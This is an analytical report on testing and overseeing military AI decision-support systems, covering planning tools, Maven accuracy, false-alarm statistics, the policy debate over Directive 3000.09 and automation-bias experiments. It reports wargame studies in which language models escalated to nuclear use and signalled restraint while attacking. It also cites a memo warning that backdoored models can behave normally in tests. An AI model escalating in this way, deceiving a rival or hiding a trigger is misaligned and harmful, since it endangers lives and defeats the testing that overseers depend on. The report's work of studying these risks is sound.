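Language models can also draft courses of action. A planner enters the mission, the available forces and what the staff believes about the enemy, and the model proposes several plans. Other software may then check fuel, distances and timing.

Suppose a planner had entered the false report about the Chinese ship. The model might propose a boarding by helicopter at night, a boarding by small boat at dawn, or a blockade that forces the ship into port. The staff could compare these plans for speed and danger, correct the weather forecast and add a medical team. These changes would improve the plan without testing the claim about the cargo. Choosing among three options would also look like careful deliberation, although all three assume that the ship is carrying nuclear components.

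The displayed chance of success can also hide doubt about the intelligence behind a plan. If a report claims that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components, and a boarding would succeed 90% of the time when that claim is true, the planning tool may display "90%". But if the claim has only a 60% chance of being true, the chance of seizing nuclear components is 54%, and there is a 40% chance that American troops would be boarding a harmless ship.

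In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports Major General Robert Claude's account of the results. People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the software's plans were workable, and some of the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuitable for the weather.

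The Air Force announced better results after a later experiment, rating 97% of the best software's solutions as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human solutions, which took about 19 minutes. The speed advantage is too large to dismiss. The quality comparison is weaker because it uses the best of several programs, which favors the software unless the Air Force also chose the best human team. The figures concern planning software, which need not be a language model. They also measure whether a plan suits the situation given to the planner, so a plan to board a harmless ship could pass if the exercise described the ship as hostile.

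Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may rest on a false correlation, so counting successes will not settle whether a planning tool is good. Staff can still check the facts a plan depends on, even when they cannot judge the plan by its outcome. A planner can list those facts, change the most important one and run the tool again. If the tool still recommends a boarding after the planner changes the cargo to machine parts, it is not using the evidence properly. If the recommendation changes, the staff knows which fact to verify first.

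### Language models in wargames

A false premise does more harm if the planning tool also tends to recommend force. Researchers have looked for this tendency by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4 Base. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences after each turn. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

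All five models escalated in some games, including games with a peaceful start, and their escalation was often hard to predict. Several built up their arms, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4 Base was the most violent, but it had not received the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so it is a poor guide to a product an army would use. The size of the increases in escalation also depends on the researchers' scoring scale, which gave a nuclear attack 60 points and other violent escalation 28. All these models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly as the start of this line of research.

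Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The two could differ, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

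In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or chose any other option that made concessions to its rival, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won 75% of the games with a deadline, but it was restrained and lost every game without one, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer.

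Payne also included accidents, in which an action went further than the model had chosen. They occurred in 86% of the games. These accidents are the closest the study comes to a false alarm, because the rival had to interpret an attack more severe than anyone had intended.

These results may not apply to real crises. There were only twenty-one games, and more games with the same rules would reveal little about how the models behave under other rules. The models had been told to win a contest for territory and survival, so any reluctance to give ground may partly reflect those instructions. No real lives were at stake, and the models' training text contains many stories in which nuclear crises go badly. No comparable group of people played the game, so the 95% figure does not show that people would have been more cautious.

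For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then used language models to simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. These results suggest that planners should not assume a model will give the advice an experienced officer would give.

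These results are most relevant to an officer who asks a model how an adversary will respond. If the model's forecasts reflect its own behaviour in the games, it may predict escalation where a real government would look for a way out. Staff should ask for the evidence behind the forecast and have someone who knows the adversary write a separate one. None of the studies measured how often a planning tool would cause a war, and no armed force is known to have given a chatbot the authority that the models had in the games.

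### How to check a report before acting on it

The senators wrote in their letter that strong standards should ensure that no circulated intelligence product "contains AI-generated errors". That aim is reasonable, but no procedure can guarantee it. Staff can follow a standard that every claim used to justify force must have a source that a named person has opened and read. CNN's sources said there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before operational use, so the care taken may now depend on the unit.

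Checking begins with dividing the text into separate claims and finding the original passage for each. A citation is not enough, because a language model can cite a real document that does not support its sentence. For the invented report about vacuum pumps, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the report | Original evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is carrying 40 vacuum pumps | The manifest lists "vacuum pumps, 40 units" | Supported |
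| The pumps are suitable for uranium enrichment | The manifest gives no model or specifications | Unsupported |
| The buyer works for a weapons program | An intercept mentions "the special order" but names no ship or buyer | Unsupported |

At three minutes per claim, the staff would need two hours to check a report with 40 claims. They should start with the three claims that the decision to board the ship depends on, which would take nine minutes. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers only 30 nautical miles in two hours, so a navy that can follow it usually has time to check the other claims too.

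Tracing sources will not reveal evidence that the model left out. To find it, a second analyst should work from the manifest and the intercepts without seeing the AI summary, because anyone who has read "enrichment components" will find it harder to recognize ordinary pumps. The second analyst's question should be neutral, such as "What is this cargo, and who normally buys it?", and at least one person involved should know about industrial equipment. The check loses most of its value if the second analyst runs the documents through the same chatbot.

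This takes too long to do for every summary of the day's cargo flights, so agencies could reserve the full procedure for reports that might lead to an attack, a boarding or a confrontation with another state, and check a random sample of the rest. If the two analysts disagree, the commander should receive both accounts and the passage they disagree about, because averaging their confidence levels would hide the disagreement.

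The report also needs labels on the passages that AI wrote. A single label such as "AI-assisted" on the first page will soon mean nothing if most reports carry it. Labels are more useful if they show whether the model translated or reformatted the text or drew a conclusion itself, and if they name the person who checked the passage. They must stay in place when someone copies the text or uses AI to reformat it. The agency should also keep the analyst's question, the model's version and the retrieved documents, so that investigators can later tell whether the model invented a claim or misread a source. If the sentence about the Chinese ship's cargo had been labeled "chatbot's conclusion from the manifest, not checked", the officers who received it would have had a reason to call Hawaii before any aircraft took off.

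## Testing a system and approving its use

Before a commander relies on a system, testers should find out how often it raises false alarms and in which conditions. They do this by running it on cases whose answers they already know, so much of the work is choosing the cases.

### Choosing the cases

In the summer of 2020, an AI program picked out a target in satellite images. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked the target and agreed with the program, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The program had labeled it correctly, but a tank that nobody can drive is harmless in a war. Testers have to decide before a test whether marking such a tank, a wreck or a decoy counts as a success or a false alarm. If they decide after seeing the results,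 they will be tempted to pick whichever answer improves the score.

They also have to decide what counts as one case. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 images of harmless ships, and a drone photographs each passing ship 500 times. If the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless ships will trigger at least one false alarm. Because a navy sends patrol aircraft to ships, a ship's whole passage through the area is a better unit than a single image.

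The test needs two collections of harmless cases. Testers use the first, an ordinary mix of tankers, ferries and fishing boats, to estimate the false-alarm rate in service. They use the second to find weaknesses, so it contains cases likely to fool the system, such as the *Marta* beside a naval base with its transponder jammed. Combining the two would give a misleading rate, because difficult cases would be more common than in service. The correct answers for both collections should come from evidence that the system does not use, such as port records or an inspection on board.

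Engineers often shuffle all their images and keep a random tenth for testing. If they have 10,000 images of 500 ships, nearly every ship in the test set will also be in the training set, so the score will be a poor measure of how well the system handles unfamiliar ships. The Modern War Institute (2026) notes that algorithms are reliable only in conditions like those they were trained in. Testers should therefore keep all images from some ports, seasons and sensors out of the training set and use them for testing.

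Held-back data also lose their value with repeated use. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, the Pentagon narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. Suppose someone made a similar choice using a test of 100 images, and all 1,500 algorithms had a true accuracy of 60%. The top two dozen would average about 72% on that test by luck, then fall back to 60% on new images.

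### Errors by condition, and confidence scores

An overall false-alarm rate can hide poor results in fog or for grain carriers. Testers should therefore report separate rates by weather, place, sensor, type of ship and whether data were missing, along with the number of cases used to calculate each rate.

To check calibration, testers group the system's claims by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. These are invented results for 1,000 ships:

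| Stated probability of a threat | Ships | Real threats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 65% | 30 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of ships, is 11.5 points. Engineers call this the expected calibration error. A buyer might consider it tolerable, but a commander who acts only on scores above 90% depends entirely on the last row, where 35% of the ships are harmless. Ships with a score of 95% are also less likely to be threats than ships with a score of 80%, and relabelling the scores would not fix this.

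A small group of claims gives only a rough measure of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 claims at 90% confidence, 20 to 25 of them may well be right. Testers should also score each percentage against the claim that users think it supports. Users took the *Marta*'s 85% as confidence that an attack was imminent, not as confidence in the type of ship.

### Testing the full chain with its users

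The *Marta*'s data passed through seven steps before reaching the commander. If each step independently added a serious error in 1% of harmless cases, and nobody caught any of them, 6.8% of harmless cases would reach the commander with a serious error. Testing the seven steps separately will not reveal the real figure, which could be lower because later steps may correct earlier errors, or higher because one error can cause another.

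Testers can instead feed in the sensor data for a known harmless ship and read the resulting briefing. They can then introduce faults, for example by setting a clock four seconds wrong, removing the transponder signal, or putting the correction to an old record in an unconnected database, as happened with the school in Minab. For each fault, they note whether the briefing describes a threat and whether any warning appears on a screen.

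Testers can't try every combination of failures, since Maven's 179 or so data feeds alone form about 16,000 pairs. They could realistically break each feed once and then try the pairs that engineers consider most dangerous. The test should also run at a realistic pace. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If 1% were wrong at both speeds, the staff would have 50 errors a day to catch instead of 10, so a test at the old pace would be a poor guide to how many they would catch at the new one.

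The test should involve the officers who will use the system, working with their usual screens and workload. Half of them, chosen at random, can judge the same cases without it. Testers then compare the two groups' final decisions, since a system with fewer errors can still lead to worse decisions if its errors are harder to notice.

Large exercises are a natural setting for testing these systems. Probasco describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with its frontline users through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, and the Army's V Corps used Maven in Warfighter Exercise 26-03, according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. But an exercise without enemies would be a poor use of a corps's time, so most contacts in an exercise may be hostile, and users may learn that alarms are usually right. Some sessions should therefore contain no threats, and users should not know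 which ones.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a navy wants proof that a system marks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless ships, and the system completes n independent trials without a false alarm. If its real false-alarm rate is f, the probability of that clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of f that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

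f ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials with no false alarms, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no false alarms, or more trials if any occur.

| False alarms in the test | Upper 95% limit | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
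| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

Testers need to choose one of these rows before they start. If they keep adding trials until the system passes, they will sometimes approve one whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. Good systems will also often fail the shortest test. A system with a real rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a false alarm. It has a 57% chance of passing the longest test in the table, which allows five false alarms.

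A system that never raised an alarm would pass all of these tests, so testers must include real threats too. By the same rule, a system that detects all 60 hostile ships in a test could still have a miss rate of 5%.

The most important requirement is that the trials be independent. A drone camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes. If it films the same fishing boat throughout and the classifier gives every frame the same label, the navy has run only one trial.

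Most tests fall between these extremes. Suppose the 30,000 images show 100 boats, with 300 images of each. Statisticians correct for the overlap by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of images per boat and ρ measures how strongly the results for one boat agree, from 0 to 1. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 images count as about 970 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 0.3%, thirty times the figure the navy hoped to prove. If ρ is 1, the images count as 100 trials and the limit is 3%.

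A set of independent trials can also include too few in a particular condition. If 30,000 trials produce no false alarms but only 150 of them took place in snow, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate in snow is 2%, however low the overall limit is.

Harmless ships are easy to find, so the navy could test the software by running it alongside the normal watch, with nobody acting on its alarms. In a strait with 200 ships a day, it would record 30,000 passages in five months, although a ferry that crosses every morning should not count as a new trial each time. For rarer cases, such as friendly jets returning during a missile attack, testers cannot get 30,000 real trials. They can use simulations, but they should then state that the low false-alarm rate comes from simulation and has not been shown in the field.

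### Maven against human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven fall far short of such a test. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A Bloomberg feature by Manson made the figures public in early 2024, and OODA Loop summarised it on 29 February. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in Ukraine, besides the trouble with snow, the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

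Older figures differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy a week after the first combat trials. Lawfare's review of Manson's book says that special operators found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong. These accounts may not conflict, because a system can label most real vehicles correctly and still raise more false alarms than true ones. The same review says that during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

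Since then, most published figures have been about volume. For example, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the US could strike in a day. There seems to be no newer public comparison of Maven's accuracy with analysts' accuracy. Engineers have had years to improve the models, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to Maven in late 2026.

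Even for its own time, the comparison does not show whether Maven or the analysts were better for the job. Suppose 100 of 10,000 satellite images contain a tank, and the analysts have time to examine 2,000 images. Working alone, they look at about 20 of the tanks and find 17. Maven examines all 10,000 images and marks 60 of the tanks. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also marks 198 harmless images, and the analysts can easily check all 258. If they recognise 84% of the tanks in the marked images, they confirm about 50, nearly three times as many as they found alone.

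With a false-alarm rate of 50%, however, Maven would mark about 5,000 images, and the analysts could check only two-fifths of them. They would confirm about 20 tanks, hardly more than without Maven. The case for Maven therefore depends on its false-alarm rate, which the 60% and 84% figures do not show.

A fair comparison would test people and software on the same images, from places new to both, with correct answers from an independent source. It would report each group's detection rate, false-alarm rate and time taken. It would also include a third group, made up of analysts working with the software, since that is how armed forces say they use it. The test would need enough cases to measure the difference reliably. With 100 objects per group, the 24-point difference could plausibly be from 12 to 36 points, and with 20 per group it could be zero.

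### What an approval should cover

A test supports use only in conditions like those of the test, so the most useful approval is narrow. A navy might approve the ship classifier for use in two named sea areas, in daylight, to choose where to send patrol aircraft. It would forbid using the classifier to nominate targets, a separate task for which nobody has tested it. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) similarly distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets.

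General-purpose language models make such limits harder to keep, because a user can give them a new task by typing a sentence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Anthropic had not validated its Claude model for compiling target lists. An Anthropic official called this the company's chief worry. Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress the danger, but the practical problem is real, because approving a use requires both the developer's knowledge of what it tested and the military's knowledge of what it asked the model to do.

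CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for using these systems, and that operators in lethal operations pass an exam to qualify. It also proposes recertifying whole units regularly, because new staff may not know what their predecessors learned about the system's faults.

The approval should also state when the unit must switch the system off. If the ship classifier normally raises about 209 alarms per 10,000 ships, random variation will rarely push the count above 255, so that can be the limit. A higher count means something has changed. There may be more attackers, the weather may be new to the model, or a sensor may be broken. The unit should use manual checks until it knows the cause. It has to practise those checks, or an enemy who can push the count past the limit with decoys will leave it without a working method.

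After an update, testers should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose false alarms fall from 200 to 150, but 60 of the 150 concern ships that the old version had correctly not flagged. The new version is better overall, but operators who have learned the old version's mistakes will not expect those 60. A computer that takes one second per case can replay 30,000 stored cases in just over eight hours. Testers still need some fresh cases, because developers may have tuned the new version to the stored ones.

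Testers won't know to retest a system if its supplier changes the model without telling anyone. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule's stated purpose is to protect the troops' access to AI, but it would also give testers a chance to retest the system before the change.

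Logs should record the input, model version, threshold, output and the user's decision, and later what the object turned out to be. They must include alarms that users rejected, or nobody can calculate precision. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want models to keep a readable record of their reasoning. Such a record can help an investigator, but a model's written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced its answer. The memo also warns that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but changes its behavior when a particular trigger appears. A test set is unlikely to contain the trigger, so good test results are weak evidence that a model hasn't been sabotaged in this way.

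Units can learn from near misses, the false alarms that staff catch before they cause harm. If staff catch 95% of serious false alarms, there are 19 near misses for every one that causes harm. CSET suggests that each unit appoint a responsible-AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record mishaps. The aborted boarding of the Chinese ship would clearly belong in that record. Commanders should not punish units for reporting many near misses, because a unit that reports none may have stopped looking for them.

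### Whether Directive 3000.09 leaves a gap

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this wording excludes software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. In their view, the exclusion rests on a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement because a person gives the final approval.

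The distinction can have odd results. The directive applies to a missile that chooses its own target, but not to software on a headquarters computer that chooses the same target and has an officer approve it after 20 seconds. The same mistake could kill the same people in either case. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want human review of each target at every stage and a legal review of the software.

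The Pentagon says the existing rules of command are enough. An official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive requires commanders who use the weapons it covers to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, whoever picked the target.

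That reply establishes who is responsible, but not how a commander can learn the error rate. No watch officer can run 30,000 trials, and a screen full of confident labels looks the same whether the false-alarm rate is 0.01% or 5%. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Command rules that worked with many specialists may work less well with fewer.

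The stronger objection to extending the directive is practical. A House proposal for the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Read broadly, this could include weather forecasts and fuel calculators. If each update needed senior approval, units might also keep using a faulty version while they waited for the repaired one. Basing the rules on the consequences of an error would avoid most of these problems, with strict tests for target recommendations and light ones for a summary of cargo flights. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

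Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and that it could be useful for Congress to put human judgement into law. The Senate's bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that the House had passed its bill, the Senate had not taken up its own, and staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027.

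Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and standard test methods within 120. There is no clear public sign that either has appeared. The memorandum does not explicitly require the Pentagon to apply the directive to decision-support systems, but it does require testing of AI across national security work, so these systems are still subject to some rules.

### The January 2026 strategy and the loss of testers

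In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the strategy set new timelines for AI development, told the department to measure how new tools affect its missions, and called for an "AI first" fighting force. It also redefined "responsible AI" to include the use of models without company restrictions on lawful military use. The mission measurements could help testers, but only if they include false alarms as well as targets found per hour.

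Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI. This is reasonable for some tools, since an army that waits years for a better map may lose people in the meantime. The argument is much weaker for a tool whose error rate nobody has measured, because then nobody can compare the two risks. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI, and that testing helps show operators a system's limits.

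The office that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of its strategy's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, so ten answers cannot show how common these problems are. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because a unit won't know to switch off a failing system if nobody is watching its error rate.

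In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks that weapons work before troops get them. The order reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 uniformed staff and one senior executive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put the previous total at about 94, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), relying on GAO, gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save about $300 million a year.

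GAO (2026) found in June that the cuts limited how deeply and widely the office could oversee weapons, and that the end of work on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track purchasing scheme, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These figures cover weapons programmes in general and do not show that Maven or any other decision-support system received less testing, but they make it less likely that an independent office has the staff to test one thoroughly.

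The June memorandum calls for a new AI test range if Congress provides the money. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September plan that gives a joint task force a role in the operational testing of autonomous systems. The task force would also train with and deploy those systems, so it would judge them less independently than the office that lost its staff. The plan covers autonomous systems rather than software that advises commanders.

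America's allies have written broader rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with separate British and NATO wording. Britain's main directive on military AI, JSP 936, dates from 2024 and applies to AI across defence, including decision-support systems that are not weapons. In 2021, NATO members adopted principles of responsible use that call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Neither document sets a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum number of trials, so British and allied commanders still have to ask their testers for both.

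## Judging an alert before using force

Even a well-tested system raises some false alarms, so armed forces rely on people to catch them. An officer who gets an alert about the *Marta* can do things the software cannot, such as calling the port to ask whether it is expecting a grain carrier, or deciding that the navy has time to watch the ship for another hour. But a reviewer who sees only "naval supply ship, 0.85" cannot tell a correct alert from a false one, so their approval adds no evidence that the alert is correct.

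The ICRC calls this kind of approval a "rubber stamp". It says reviewers must understand the system's limits in the conditions where they use it and be able in practice to disregard its output. An officer who can approve an alert with one click but has to justify every rejection to a general will tend to approve.

Commanders can look for rubber-stamping in the records. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms, and testers have found that about 10% of such alarms are false. If reviewers reject only ten, they have let through at least 90 of the 100 or so false ones. Rejecting 100 alarms would not prove that they had rejected the right ones, so commanders also need to test reviewers on cases with known answers. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 buildings known to be civilian, they are missing roughly 30% of the errors. This test is safest in an exercise, because a planted target could end up on a real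 strike list.

### How many reviewers a target list needs

Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours at 30 minutes each takes 500 person-hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The time per target makes an enormous difference:

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
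| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

In one officer's disputed account of Lavender, he spent 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could approve the whole list within a shift. A cell of 20 people, the reported size of the 18th Airborne Corps' cell, would have less than ten minutes per target even if everyone did nothing but review.

These figures assume that targets arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If half the list arrives in the first six hours, about 42 people have to work at once. If two people review each target separately, the army needs 125 reviewers instead of 63. Good software can reduce the work by gathering the evidence on one screen, but if it also raises the number of targets from 1,000 a day to 5,000, the army needs more than 300 reviewers.

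An army short of reviewers can give more of their time to the most worrying targets, which might be buildings close to homes or targets with old evidence. With the same 500 hours, it could spend two hours on each of the 100 most worrying targets and 20 minutes on each of the other 900. The software's confidence scores are a poor guide to which targets need more time unless testers have checked how well calibrated the scores are.

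Fixed targets can also be reviewed before a war starts, when nine people could work through the 1,000 in a week. Someone would still have to check each target for changes shortly before it is attacked, but that takes much less time than a first review.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Reviewers with enough time can still accept a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

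Automation bias can lead an officer to make an error of commission, such as firing at the *Marta* because of a wrong label despite a clear radio reply from its crew. It can also lead to an error of omission, such as ignoring an armed boat in plain sight because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion can cause a false alarm too, for example when a crew decides that an aircraft is hostile even though software has correctly marked it as civilian.

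A more accurate system can make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. He adds that people may lose the skills to check it if they leave most of the work to software.

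Reviewers do pay less attention when a system is more accurate, but a less accurate system is not necessarily safer. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 alerts and reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better system is wrong in 30 of 1,000, but its complacent reviewers catch six, so 24 get through. If engineers cut the errors to ten, no more than ten can get through, even if nobody checks the alerts. An army has to measure both the system's errors and how many of them reviewers catch to know whether a more accurate system lets fewer errors through.

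### Two experiments with aircraft pictures

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) examines how people respond to advice about a possible enemy. The study involved about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail against a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. They had 10 seconds per picture in the five easier rounds and 7 seconds in the five harder ones, where something completely hid one of the features.

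After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also told them that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

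Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human. The estimated probability that AI advice would change an answer was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

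This is plausible, but changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice could be right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. Among participants who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

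In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
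| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not take up correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the 3.9% and 9.0% figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. These higher figures are more useful to an officer who wants to know how often people accept a false alarm.

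The 45% is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, although they accept that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. A bigger problem, judging by the counts, is that the figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so they had nothing to change. The cadets got correct advice in about 258 rounds, and 229 of those count as aversion, even though the cadets had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly.

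If the cadets' first answers were as good in the timed rounds as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 were wrong, and the cadets used the advice to correct 29 of those, or about half. By the same calculation, the public, who got 52% right in practice, corrected about a fifth of their wrong answers. These estimates are rough because the time limit probably made first answers worse. Still, the cadets may have been much better at using good advice, even though the two published rates are almost the same.

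The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real use, but in the experiment an adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right than an untested one. A commander should therefore ask for the measured error rate rather than rely on a label such as "tested".

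It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, but it also selects them, and they were better at recognising the aircraft. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's wing does not depend on knowledge of technology. This argument is good for identifying aircraft in pictures but weaker for trust in AI. They acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

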